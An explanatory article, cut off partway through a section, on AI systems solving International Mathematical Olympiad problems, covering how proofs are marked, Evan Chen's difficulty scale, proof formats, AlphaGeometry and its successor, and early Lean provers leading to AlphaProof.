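# AI at the Mathematical Olympiad, from AlphaGeometry (2024) to the Gold-Medal Scores of 2025

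## What the olympiad asks and how machine proofs are judged

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. Seven countries took part in the first, in Romania in 1959, and 117 in the most recent, in Shanghai in July 2026. Each country may send up to six students, who work alone under exam conditions. Since January 2024, AI developers have been trying their systems on the same problems, and the systems have gone from solving only geometry problems to earning full marks. Understanding those results requires knowing how proofs are marked, how marks determine medals, and who or what decides whether a machine's proof is correct.

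### Marks and medals

The exam is held on two consecutive mornings. Each morning, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and the IMO's *Regulations* allow them only writing and drawing instruments. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory (the properties of whole numbers) and combinatorics (counting and arrangement). According to the IMO, the planned order from easiest to hardest is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each morning starts with a fairly accessible problem and ends with one that few contestants solve.

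The problems should also be new, and the Jury, which consists mainly of the team leaders, keeps them secret until the exam. This matters even more for AI than for students, because a language model may have been trained on the solutions to every past olympiad, which researchers call contamination. Testing the model on a paper that is still secret ensures that it has not been trained on the official solutions.

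Every solution must be a proof that covers all cases. Some problems ask for a number or formula, but the research group Epoch AI (2025) notes that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points. Markers use a scheme that the Jury has approved. Each team's leaders assess its scripts, and coordinators whom the host organisation recruits worldwide assess them independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7 for each script. Disputes go to the chief coordinator and, if necessary, to the Jury.

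Contestants tend to get nearly all or nearly none of the points on a problem. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) list 36 scores for the six members of the UK team, and 34 of them are a 7, a 1 or a 0. One exception was problem 2 in 2017, when the marking scheme was so generous that students with hardly any of the solution got 4 or 5 points.

Medals depend on rank. The Jury may give medals to at most half the contestants, unless two thirds of its members vote for more, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 Jury members have debated and voted on the medal boundaries using charts that show how many medals each choice would produce, without seeing the scores.

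The score needed for gold changes from year to year. The IMO's *Results* list the cutoff as 29 of 42 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A score of 24 won gold in 2021 but bronze in 2022. Ties add more luck. Marcus (2025) reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that 45 of the 72 gold medallists in 2025 scored exactly 35, so a cutoff one point higher would have removed well over half the golds. A medal is even less informative for a machine, because the cutoff reflects what that year's students found hard, and Epoch AI points out that people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons.

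### Rating the difficulty of a paper

Most analysts of AI results measure problem difficulty with ratings by one person, the US coach Evan Chen. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates every IMO problem since 2000 in steps of 5, from 0 (too easy for the IMO) to a practical maximum of about 50. Students from the ten strongest countries should solve a problem rated 15 comfortably. A rating of 25 is the lowest at which members of those teams might struggle, and at 40 no country should expect full marks from its whole team. Chen calls a 50 "brutal", and perhaps five or fewer contestants in the world solve it. He assumes a well-trained student and counts fiddly details as well as ideas, so a long routine calculation can rate high.

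The ratings show how much papers differ.

| Year | MOHS ratings, problems 1 to 6 | Sum | Average share of marks earned | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15, 45, 45, 15, 20, 35 | 175 | 28% | 24 |
| 2022 | 10, 15, 40, 10, 20, 40 | 135 | 48% | 34 |
| 2023 | 5, 25, 30, 10, 35, 45 | 150 | 42% | 32 |
| 2024 | 5, 25, 45, 10, 35, 40 | 160 | 38% | 29 |

In 2021 the Jury put a problem that Chen rates 45 in the second slot, where contestants expect medium difficulty, and scores fell sharply. Over these four years the cutoff falls as the sum of the ratings rises. The relationship is weaker in earlier years (2019 has a sum of only 130 and a cutoff of 31), and it is not independent evidence, since Chen consults the contest statistics when rating problems.

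Chen's ratings do not always follow the average marks, though. Problems 2 and 3 of 2017 are both rated 40, yet contestants averaged 2.3 points on problem 2 and 0.04 on problem 3. According to Chen, problem 2 was marked leniently and took up time that students needed for problem 3, so the averages alone would make problem 3 look far harder than it was.

The document describes the ratings as one expert's personal opinion. Chen (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, advises advanced students to stop using them, because people's egos get involved in arguments about difficulty. A second rater who tried to match the scale reports in *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)* an average of 4.5 points below Chen on problems that the rater had solved, and 6.7 points above on problems that the rater could not solve. A gap of 5 points between two problems therefore means little, but a gap of 20 probably reflects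 a real difference in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) still relies heavily on the ratings, on the ground that nothing closer to an authoritative opinion exists.

### One theorem, three kinds of proof

AI systems have produced olympiad proofs in ordinary prose, in a specialized language for geometry, and in Lean, a general proof language. A small theorem illustrates the differences: if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles opposite them. A prose proof might run as follows.

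> Let ABC be a triangle with AB = AC, and let M be the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM have AB = AC, BM = CM and the side AM in common. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

The point M is not in the statement of the theorem. The prover adds it to make the argument work, so geometers call it an auxiliary construction. Finding the right one is often the hard part of an olympiad geometry problem.

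Proofs in ordinary language need no translation and take the same form as students' proofs, but people have to check them. A reader can accept a gap because the missing step looks obvious or the surrounding text is fluent, and two readers can disagree about how many points to deduct for it. Even experts get details wrong. Chen at first dismissed the opening problem of the 2017 olympiad as too easy for the contest, then made several mistakes while writing up the solution.

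The same argument in a geometry language, with the notation slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
given      cong a b a c
construct  m = midpoint b c
derive     cong m b m c
derive     congruent_triangles a b m a c m
derive     eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

Here `cong a b a c` means segments AB and AC have equal length, and the last line means the angle between lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The `derive` lines come from a symbolic engine, a program that uses fixed rules to derive every consequence of given facts, so no step can rely on intuition.

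But someone first has to translate the problem into this vocabulary, which cannot express much of mathematics, including questions about prime numbers. A mistake in the translation goes undetected, because the engine will then correctly prove a different theorem. A mistake about the figure can also go undetected. Many geometric rules hold only under certain conditions, such as three points not lying on a line, and engines of this type commonly test these conditions on a numerically drawn diagram instead of proving them.

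Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs from any branch of mathematics. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. In Lean the theorem reads:

```
open EuclideanGeometry

theorem base_angles (A B C : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2))
    (h : dist A B = dist A C) : ∠ A B C = ∠ A C B :=
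  angle_eq_angle_of_dist_eq h
```

The first line of the theorem introduces three points in the plane. The next line gives the assumption, named `h`, that A is equally far from B and C, followed by the claim about the angles. Everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof is short because mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contains the result under the name in the last line. An olympiad problem usually has no such entry, and its proof can run to hundreds of lines.

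A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long it is, but still has to check the statement. Errors arise in formalisation, the translation of a problem into a formal statement (called autoformalisation when a model does it). The Lean version above, for example, does not require A, B and C to be distinct. If A and B coincide, there is no angle at B in the ordinary sense, but mathlib defines it by convention as a right angle. This is harmless in this theorem, but a similar convention could unintentionally make another formal statement false or trivially true.

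Problems that ask for all numbers with some property pose a different difficulty. If a solver may write the answer in any form, it can restate the question by answering "the set of all numbers with that property."

Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of IMO problems in Lean, warns that the English texts of past problems on which it draws frequently contradict each other. Mathlib long lacked basic geometry vocabulary, and Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*, lists the definitions it still needed before all past IMO geometry problems could be stated cleanly. The accompanying *IMO Lean formalization conventions* argue that all entrants in a given year should work from one shared Lean version, since a team that writes its own statements may bias them in its own favour. Human judges still play some part, as when the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers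 applied the IMO's rules to score the solutions that Google DeepMind's mostly Lean-based system produced for the 2024 problems (Google DeepMind, 2024).

### Why proofs are hard to reward

The form of a proof also affects how a model can learn to write one. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that receive a reward. The reward has to be automatic, because nobody can mark millions of attempts by hand. If the answer is a number, a program can compare it with the stored answer. A program can't check a proof this way, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, and a single false step can invalidate an argument that otherwise matches a correct proof word for word.

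Rewarding only the final number does not solve this problem, because a model can reach the right number by guessing, or by checking small cases and assuming that the pattern continues. The training then rewards the guess as much as a sound derivation. Epoch AI cited this reliance on short answers as a reason the language models of mid-2025 were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs.

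Lean is one solution, because its kernel can check any number of attempts, but it requires a large supply of formal problems and models that write Lean well. Another is to have a second model grade the prose, but then the reward is only as good as the grader. Test designers face the same problem. In *RIMO*, Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) rewrote 335 IMO problems, partly to avoid the noise that model-based judges and flawed reference solutions add to the scores. In an interview with Scientific American, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei contrasted prose proofs with poetry, where readers disagree much more about what is good. People share clear criteria for judging proofs, but there was no program that could apply them reliably.

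### The contest as a target for AI

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge on an online forum for Lean users in September 2019. The task was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Under the rules proposed on the challenge's web page, the AI would receive each problem in Lean and answer with a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel would have to be able to check within ten minutes. The AI would have the same four and a half hours per session as a student, but unlimited computing power. It could not consult the internet, and its developers had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

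There was no partial credit, so a machine's score would always be a multiple of seven. A gold cutoff of 29 would therefore require five complete solutions, the same number as a cutoff of 35.

According to an early version of the page, Lean was used on both sides to remove human judges. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, objected, only half seriously, that the judges would then be unable to say why they should trust the solution or why it deserved gold. Under de Moura's (2019) announcement, *IMO Grand Challenge*, another forum member joked that the AI might find a contradiction in Lean instead. In 2020, de Moura told Quanta Magazine that an entry in that year's contest would "probably get a zero". The team first had to fill gaps in mathlib just to be able to state all the problems.

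In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) with a fund of $10 million. In *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, the firm promised $5 million to the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal standard in a competition approved by the organisers, and up to $5 million more for progress towards that goal. The design principles in the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* require a model to take in the problems in the format that students see. Unlike in the Grand Challenge, the model must write solutions that a panel of experts can read and mark by the usual olympiad criteria.

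Both schemes required developers to share their systems publicly. Google DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 and the gold-medal models that Google and OpenAI announced in 2025 were closed, so they would not have qualified under either scheme, whatever their marks.

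## January to July 2024: AlphaGeometry and its successor

Geometry was the first olympiad subject in which an AI system came close to the best students. On 17 January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, a program for plane geometry problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 25 of 30 problems from past IMOs, against an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. Both numbers need explaining. Other researchers have since shown that programs without a neural network can do about as well.

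Geometry was in one respect an awkward place to start, because language models learn from examples and hardly anyone had written geometry proofs in Lean or similar languages. But programmers had been working on geometry provers since the 1950s, and by 2000 they had engines that could derive many facts about a figure by applying rules. AlphaGeometry uses such an engine to produce its training examples and then to do most of the proving.

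### The engine and the language model

AlphaGeometry alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies its rules until nothing new follows. If the goal is among the derived facts, the proof is complete. If it isn't, the language model proposes an auxiliary construction, such as a midpoint or a point that completes a parallelogram, and the engine runs again on the enlarged diagram. The loop stops when the engine derives the goal or after 16 rounds.

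Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the isosceles triangle theorem from the previous section:

1. The engine receives a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the goal that the angles at B and C are equal. It applies its rules and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has two more facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line. From these it derives, as in the earlier proofs, that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, so angle ABD equals angle ACD.
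4. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle at B and C. That was the goal, and the loop ends.

Only the second step requires a guess. A bad guess only wastes time, because an extra point adds no assumption about the original figure. The example is simplified, though. A thread on the Lean users' forum, *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025), quotes this theorem from the engine's list of rules, so the real program would finish in the first step.

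The engine combines two methods. The older one, a deductive database, holds rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one" and applies them wherever they fit. The other, algebraic reasoning, handles the long chains of sums and differences that students call angle chasing. It assigns each line a direction, measured from the horizontal, so the angle between two lines is the difference between their directions. An equality between angles then takes the form a − b = c − d. Taking logarithms of lengths puts equal ratios in the same form.

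The engine collects all these equations in a matrix and applies Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it derives b = d, since both equal half of a + c. The two methods pass results back and forth until neither finds anything new, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

The language model is small, with 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 757 words and symbols. In each round, the program keeps the 512 partial constructions that the model rates as most likely and has the model generate 32 continuations of each. This is a beam search with a beam size of 512.

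### Training examples from random diagrams

The model learned entirely from proofs that the engine produced. A program generated nearly a billion random diagrams by combining constructions such as triangles, midpoints and perpendiculars. The engine then derived everything it could from each diagram. Each derived fact could serve as a theorem, with the deductions leading to it as the proof.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC and a point H, placed so that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It also contains the points D and E where those two perpendiculars meet the sides. Among many other facts, the engine derives that AH is perpendicular to BC. The program traces this conclusion back through the deductions and finds that the proof used D and E. But the theorem concerns only the triangle and H, so the program removes D and E from the problem and adds them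 to the solution as constructions. It now has a problem paired with a solution that uses auxiliary points.

This reversal is the central idea of the method. Finding a useful point for a given problem is hard, but a program that starts with a crowded diagram can look up which points a proof needed and hide them. Some of the hidden points turned out to be unnecessary, so the program also tried leaving out each subset of them and reran the engine to see whether the proof still worked.

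The computation ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were distinct. Only 9 million of these contained an auxiliary construction. The model trained first on all 100 million and then on the 9 million alone. Without the first stage, AlphaGeometry solved 21 of the 30 test problems, and without the second it solved 23. The benefit of the first stage is less obvious, because the engine makes the deductions during a search and the model only proposes points. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of a construction depends on what a particular engine can do with it, and that the model learns this from the engine's proofs.

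Contamination is a much smaller concern for AlphaGeometry than for a model trained on internet text. Trinh and colleagues found none of the 30 test problems among the synthetic theorems, though they did find nearly 20 problems from an older collection of 231, which consists mostly of moderately difficult exercises and well-known theorems. The olympiad problems were also harder than the typical training example. Only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs were longer than the average proof AlphaGeometry found for a test problem.

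### What 25 out of 30 means

The test problems came from IMO papers since 2000. Trinh and colleagues set aside combinatorial geometry, which is closer to counting and arrangement, and found that their geometry language could express 75% of the remaining geometry problems. It could not express inequalities between lengths or angles, for instance. Trinh translated the problems by hand and split some into parts, producing a benchmark of 30 problems called IMO-AG-30.

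The figure for gold medallists is an estimate. Trinh and colleagues divided contestants' points on each problem by seven, so a score of 4 counts as 0.57 of a problem. They then compared the totals with the number of problems AlphaGeometry solved. On this scale, silver medallists average 22.9 and bronze medallists 19.3. The students read the problems in ordinary language and worked under a time limit, on exams that also covered three other subjects.

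AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems at each of the 2000 and 2015 Olympiads. Evan Chen assessed these proofs and recommended full scores, which is the closest thing to an official mark. The resulting 14 points out of 42 would have been enough for a bronze medal in either year without attempting the other four problems.

Mathematicians who read the translations closely thought the score was somewhat generous. In a comment on van Doorn's (2024) forum post *AlphaGeometry*, Heather Macbeth put it at more like 21 out of 32. Two problems, from 2003 and 2004, require an "if and only if" proof, but their translations included only one direction. A 2005 problem requires a proof that a certain point exists, but the translation specified the point. AlphaGeometry also received a full point for solving half of a 2008 problem. Macbeth listed five more problems that were missing from the benchmark,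 although the language seemed able to express them. She still found the result impressive and said AlphaGeometry would generally solve the easy geometry problem on an IMO paper.

In the same discussion, Joseph Myers, who later helped to mark Google DeepMind's solutions from 2024, pointed out that AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 2 of 2002 never uses one of the conditions in the original statement. The problem is to prove that a point is the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle, given that a certain angle is less than 120°. Students who did not use this condition to rule out the centres of the three circles that touch the triangle from outside got at most 6 points. Trinh replied that the engine's rules cannot express inequalities, so the translated problem is only to prove that the point is one of these four centres. He had intended the comparison with medallists as a rough guide, and regretted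 that the press had paid more attention to it than to the comparison with other programs.

The selection of problems matters more than any of these details. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, later counted all 45 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024, which become 50 after translation. AlphaGeometry solves 27 of the 50, or 54%. On the same set, the average gold medallist scores 40.9 and the average bronze medallist 27.1. AlphaGeometry was therefore at the level of a bronze medallist on the full set, and it came close to gold only on the problems that its language could express.

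### Gaps in the proofs

Chen praised AlphaGeometry's proofs for being both readable and verifiable by machine. Later readers found gaps in the verification. For example, AlphaGeometry, like other engines of its type, uses only a numerically drawn diagram to check conditions such as which side of a line a point is on.

*Newclid* (2024), which introduces a rewritten version of the engine, points out that the correctness of AlphaGeometry's proof for problem 2 of 2009 depends on a random choice by the software. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, report an error in the proof for problem 1 of 2020, where one step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

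The 2025 forum thread began with a complaint that some of the engine's rules were false, but the poster withdrew it after finding they had misread the notation. The complaint about diagrams stood. Another forum member remarked that students often skip the same conditions, so a human marker might not object. But such a proof gives less assurance than a proof in Lean.

### How much the language model added

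In the original paper, Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry's parts separately, which gives a first estimate of how much each contributed. The deductive database alone solved 7 of the 30 problems. Adding algebraic reasoning raised this to 14, and adding the language model's constructions raised it to 25. The trained model was the best source of new points that they tried. With the same symbolic engine, hand-written rules for adding points, which Chou and colleagues had devised for an earlier program, brought the total to 18, and constructions from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, brought it to 15. GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs itself.

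The test also included Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. The method held the previous record, with 10 problems solved. It places the figure in a coordinate system and writes the assumptions and conclusion as polynomials that must equal zero, without needing clever constructions.

For the isosceles triangle, let B be (0, 0), C be (c, 0) and A be (x, y). The assumption AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to c(2x − c) = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(c − x), or, without fractions, y(c − 2x) = 0. Call the polynomial in the assumption h and the one in the conclusion g. Then

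```
c · g = −y · h
```

If h is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so g must also be zero unless c is zero. The theorem therefore holds whenever B and C are different points, a condition the calculation produces automatically. Larger problems involve many polynomials, and the method eliminates coordinates one at a time by repeated division. In principle this settles any geometry problem whose assumptions and conclusion are equations, but the polynomials can outgrow the computer's memory, and the resulting proof is of little use to a human reader.

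Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found it much stronger than the AlphaGeometry paper had reported. It solved 15 of the 30 problems, even though they could not translate 4 of them into the software they used. Trinh and colleagues had allowed up to 48 hours per problem, but on an ordinary laptop the method solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds and the last in three minutes. On the other translated problems, it ran out of memory within five minutes.

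They then counted the problems that at least one of two programs could solve. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solve 21 without a neural network. Wu's method also solves two of the five problems that the complete AlphaGeometry missed, so those two programs together solve 27, more than the gold medallists' 25.9.

The AlphaGeometry team's published reply is a footnote in the AlphaGeometry 2 paper, where they note that Sinha and colleagues claimed gold-medal performance on only a subset of IMO problems. That is correct, but the AlphaGeometry team had chosen that subset, and their original comparison with gold medallists has the same weakness. Trinh and colleagues had already argued that algebraic methods are of little interest to AI research, which looks for more general and human-like ways of finding proofs. Sinha and colleagues answer that being general and being human-like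 are separate virtues. The dispute hardly matters for judging the benchmark, since a technique from 1978 can solve half of the problems, most of them in seconds.

In December 2025, Duan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, challenged the need for a language model more directly. They kept AlphaGeometry's overall design but removed the neural network. Their simplest version, which adds points at random and reruns the engine, solved 25 of the 30 problems.

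The full system, HAGeo, chooses points by hand-written rules. It calculates the coordinates of the figure and looks for coincidences, such as a point where three or more lines and circles meet, or a midpoint that lies on an unrelated circle. It picks one such point at random, repeats this up to six times, and runs the engine on the result. With at most 4,096 attempts per problem and a 64-core processor, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. It also solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems in under 20 seconds each.

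| Method | Neural network | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first test | no | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | no | 14 |
| Wu's method, second test | no | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older hand-written rules | no | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine and Wu's method | no | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | yes | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | no | 25 |
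| *Average gold medallist* | | *25.9* |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | no | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | yes | 30 |

These results do not show that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless, because Duan and colleagues also improved the engine. Theirs runs about 24 times as fast on the 30 problems, and it can handle two points that are defined differently but turn out to be the same, which AlphaGeometry's cannot. A faster engine can test more guesses in the same time, so fewer of them need to be good. There may also be several different points that make a proof possible, which would give a random search a fair chance of finding one. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which presents a newer system of the same general type, reports that the system's constructions often differ from AlphaGeometry's on the same problems and are sometimes fewer.

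The benchmark is also easier than its origin suggests. Users of a Chinese problem-solving platform rate olympiad problems from 1 to 7, and the benchmark's 30 problems average 2.85. Duan and colleagues assembled a larger and harder set of 409 problems, averaging 3.47. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of them, the random-point strategy 50% and HAGeo 64%, with roughly equal numbers of engine runs. The AlphaGeometry result probably understates its ability, because the team had to reduce its beam size from 512 to 16 to fit their hardware. In this test, the language model showed no particular advantage on harder problems. AlphaGeometry and the random-point strategy each solved 13 of the 71 problems rated 4 to 5, and 2 of the 43 rated 5 to 6.

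So AlphaGeometry's score of 25 did not require a neural network, and it is weak evidence that the model had learned anything like a student's ability to see which point to add. The training method was more original than the result. It did not need handwritten rules for adding points, which Duan and colleagues had to write, and it could in principle work in any field that has a fast deduction engine and a way to generate random problems. Trinh and colleagues admit that both are hard to build outside geometry.

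### AlphaGeometry 2

By July 2024, Google DeepMind had a much stronger version, which solved the geometry problem at that year's IMO and contributed to the company's silver-medal score. Chervonyi and colleagues changed nearly every component and published the details in 2025.

Work on AlphaGeometry 2 began with the language, because the original could express only 66% of IMO geometry problems. The original had nine kinds of statement, such as "these four points lie on a circle". AlphaGeometry 2 adds questions that ask for the size of an angle or a ratio, and equations that add up several angles or lengths. It can also express problems about movement, such as showing that one point stays on a fixed circle while another moves along a line. A problem can now define a point by three or more conditions at once, where the old language allowed at most two. These additions raised the share of problems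 the language can express to 88%. The rest involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points.

The engine became more capable because it could handle points that have different names but coincide. Suppose that lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. If a direct proof is hard, the language model can propose a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine can show that X′ also lies on b, then X′ must be the same point as X, so X lies on the circle. The first AlphaGeometry could not make this argument because it treated points with different names as different points.

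The engine also became much faster. To find similar triangles, the old version in the worst case took a number of steps that grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new one goes through every triple of points once, computes a code for each triangle's shape, and reports a match when a code repeats. Chervonyi and colleagues also rewrote the core calculation in C++, a faster programming language. They timed the engine on 25 IMO problems that it can't solve without help, where it runs until it has made every deduction it can. The average run fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

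The faster engine could generate about 300 million training theorems from diagrams up to twice as large as before, with proofs up to ten times as long. Half of the examples contained auxiliary points, up from 9%. The new language models build on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Before proposing a point, they receive more information than the old model did: the facts the engine can already prove, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and the others that appear to hold in the diagram.

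AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches in parallel, with different models and settings. Some go deep and keep few options open, some are shallow and wide, and some add several points in one step. When an attempt fails, the program saves any facts the engine proved about the original figure to a database that all the searches share. These facts remain true without the added points, so a failed construction can still provide a useful lemma for another search.

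The full system solves all 30 problems of the old benchmark and 42 (84%) of the 50 in the complete set, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9. This time, problems that the language cannot express count as failures, and they make up six of the eight unsolved problems. The other two, problem 6 of 2018 and problem 6 of 2023, require advanced techniques that the engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested the system on 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but that had never appeared in the exam, and it solved 20.

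One of these, from 2009, gives the strongest example of an unusual construction. The angle bisectors of a triangle ABC meet at I, and the three smaller triangles BIC, CIA and AIB each have an inscribed circle. The problem is to prove that if the centres of these circles form an equilateral triangle, ABC is equilateral too. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation or by contradiction, and had not expected their system to solve it. The system added more than a dozen points, most of them centres of circles through existing points, and completed the proof using only angles and ratios. They write that their geometry experts see "superhuman creativity" in many of the proofs. These experts worked with the developers, however, and HAGeo's results suggest that an odd-looking point can also come from a search with no understanding of geometry.

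The paper's experiments show how much the system depends on search. The new engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems, and the full system solves another 26 with auxiliary constructions. A language model limited to its most likely suggestion solves 2 of those 26, and with 32 varied suggestions it solves 9. A single search tree brings the overall total to 38, and several trees that share results bring it to 42. One model, combined with the new engine and a single tree, solved 27 problems after 250 training steps, as many as the first AlphaGeometry.

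Later work has relied even less on specialised training. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, a language model that uses a symbolic engine as a tool. It solves 44 of the 50 problems, including the two that AlphaGeometry 2 attempted but failed to solve. It was trained on 13,000 examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2.

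Outsiders can check less of AlphaGeometry 2 than of its predecessor. Google DeepMind released the first AlphaGeometry's code and language model, so other researchers could examine its components. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues released the engine's Python code and 27 translated problems, but not the language models or the search program, which rely on Google's internal infrastructure.

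The last change was to automate the translation of problems into the formal language, which people had done by hand for the first AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote several dozen example translations for Gemini to imitate. Gemini makes five attempts at translating each problem, then combines them into one answer in response to a further prompt. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones.

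The system also needs a numerical diagram, which is difficult to draw when a point has to satisfy several conditions. A separate program places the points roughly, then adjusts their coordinates until all the conditions hold. It found a diagram for 43 of the 44 problems. At the 2025 IMO, the automated version took the geometry problem in ordinary language and solved it in 20 seconds.

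## July 2024: AlphaProof and the silver-medal score

AlphaGeometry 2 could solve only geometry problems. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, for the other subjects. On 25 July 2024 the company announced that the two systems together had solved four of the six problems from that month's IMO. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. No AI system had reached a medal-level score on a new olympiad paper before, though the two systems worked under conditions that students do not get.

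### Lean provers before AlphaProof

OpenAI presented a Lean prover in February 2022, around the time Google DeepMind began the work that led to AlphaProof. The prover was a language model with 774 million parameters that wrote proofs one step at a time. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) lists two problems adapted from the IMO among those the prover solved.

One was problem 2 of 1964. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, the task is to prove that

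```
a²(b+c−a) + b²(c+a−b) + c²(a+b−c) ≤ 3abc
```

The model needed a single line. It called `nlinarith`, one of Lean's tactics, which are commands that run a small search program and fill in the detailed steps themselves. This tactic tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding others, and it works much better with hints about which ones to use. The model supplied the facts that (b − a)², (c − b)² and (a − c)² are never negative. These squares are the right hints because of an identity:

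```
3abc − [a²(b+c−a) + b²(c+a−b) + c²(a+b−c)]
  = ½ [(b+c−a)(b−c)² + (c+a−b)(c−a)² + (a+b−c)(a−b)²]
```

Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so no term on the right-hand side can be negative. The squares do not appear in the problem, so the model had to come up with them. The Lean version of the other problem, from 1961, was much weaker than the original. Students had to find the conditions that two constants must satisfy, whereas the Lean version stated the conditions and asked only for a proof that they hold.

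The accompanying paper, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), explains why the methods used to master Go did not carry over directly. A Go player chooses from a finite list of moves, but a prover can write any formula at any step. Polu and colleagues let the language model propose the steps, which reduces infinitely many options to a few plausible ones. A prover also has no opponent. A Go program playing itself always faces a player of its own strength, but a prover learns nothing from failing to prove a theorem far beyond its ability.

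In place of an opponent, they used a large set of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The model tried to prove them all, trained on the proofs it found, and tried again. In one experiment, they generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The model solved six at the hardest level when it was retrained after every round of search, but none without retraining, however many rounds it ran. Formal statements of olympiad-style problems were scarce, so the team formalised 327 textbook exercises by hand and suggested that machine translation might eventually supply more.

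The prover solved 41.2% of the validation problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in Lean and similar languages, up from a previous best of 29.3%. Polu and colleagues judged that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning and was very far from competing with the best students.

In November 2022, Meta AI's *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* reported a prover that brought the number of IMO problems solved to ten. The prover searched a tree of partial proofs, much as a chess program searches positions. Meta described the example it chose to show, a divisibility problem that can be solved by checking a finite number of cases, as perhaps one of the most approachable at the IMO. Before AlphaProof, Lean provers could solve some of the more accessible problems from past IMOs, sometimes in simplified form.

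### A million problems, 80 million theorems

AlphaProof uses the same basic method on a far larger scale. Google DeepMind published the details sixteen months after the contest in a Nature paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

The team first addressed the shortage of formal statements. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), Thomas Hubert told reporters that the team had fine-tuned Gemini to translate one million problems from English into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, about 80 per problem. Polu and colleagues had worked with roughly 31,000, most of them from mathlib.

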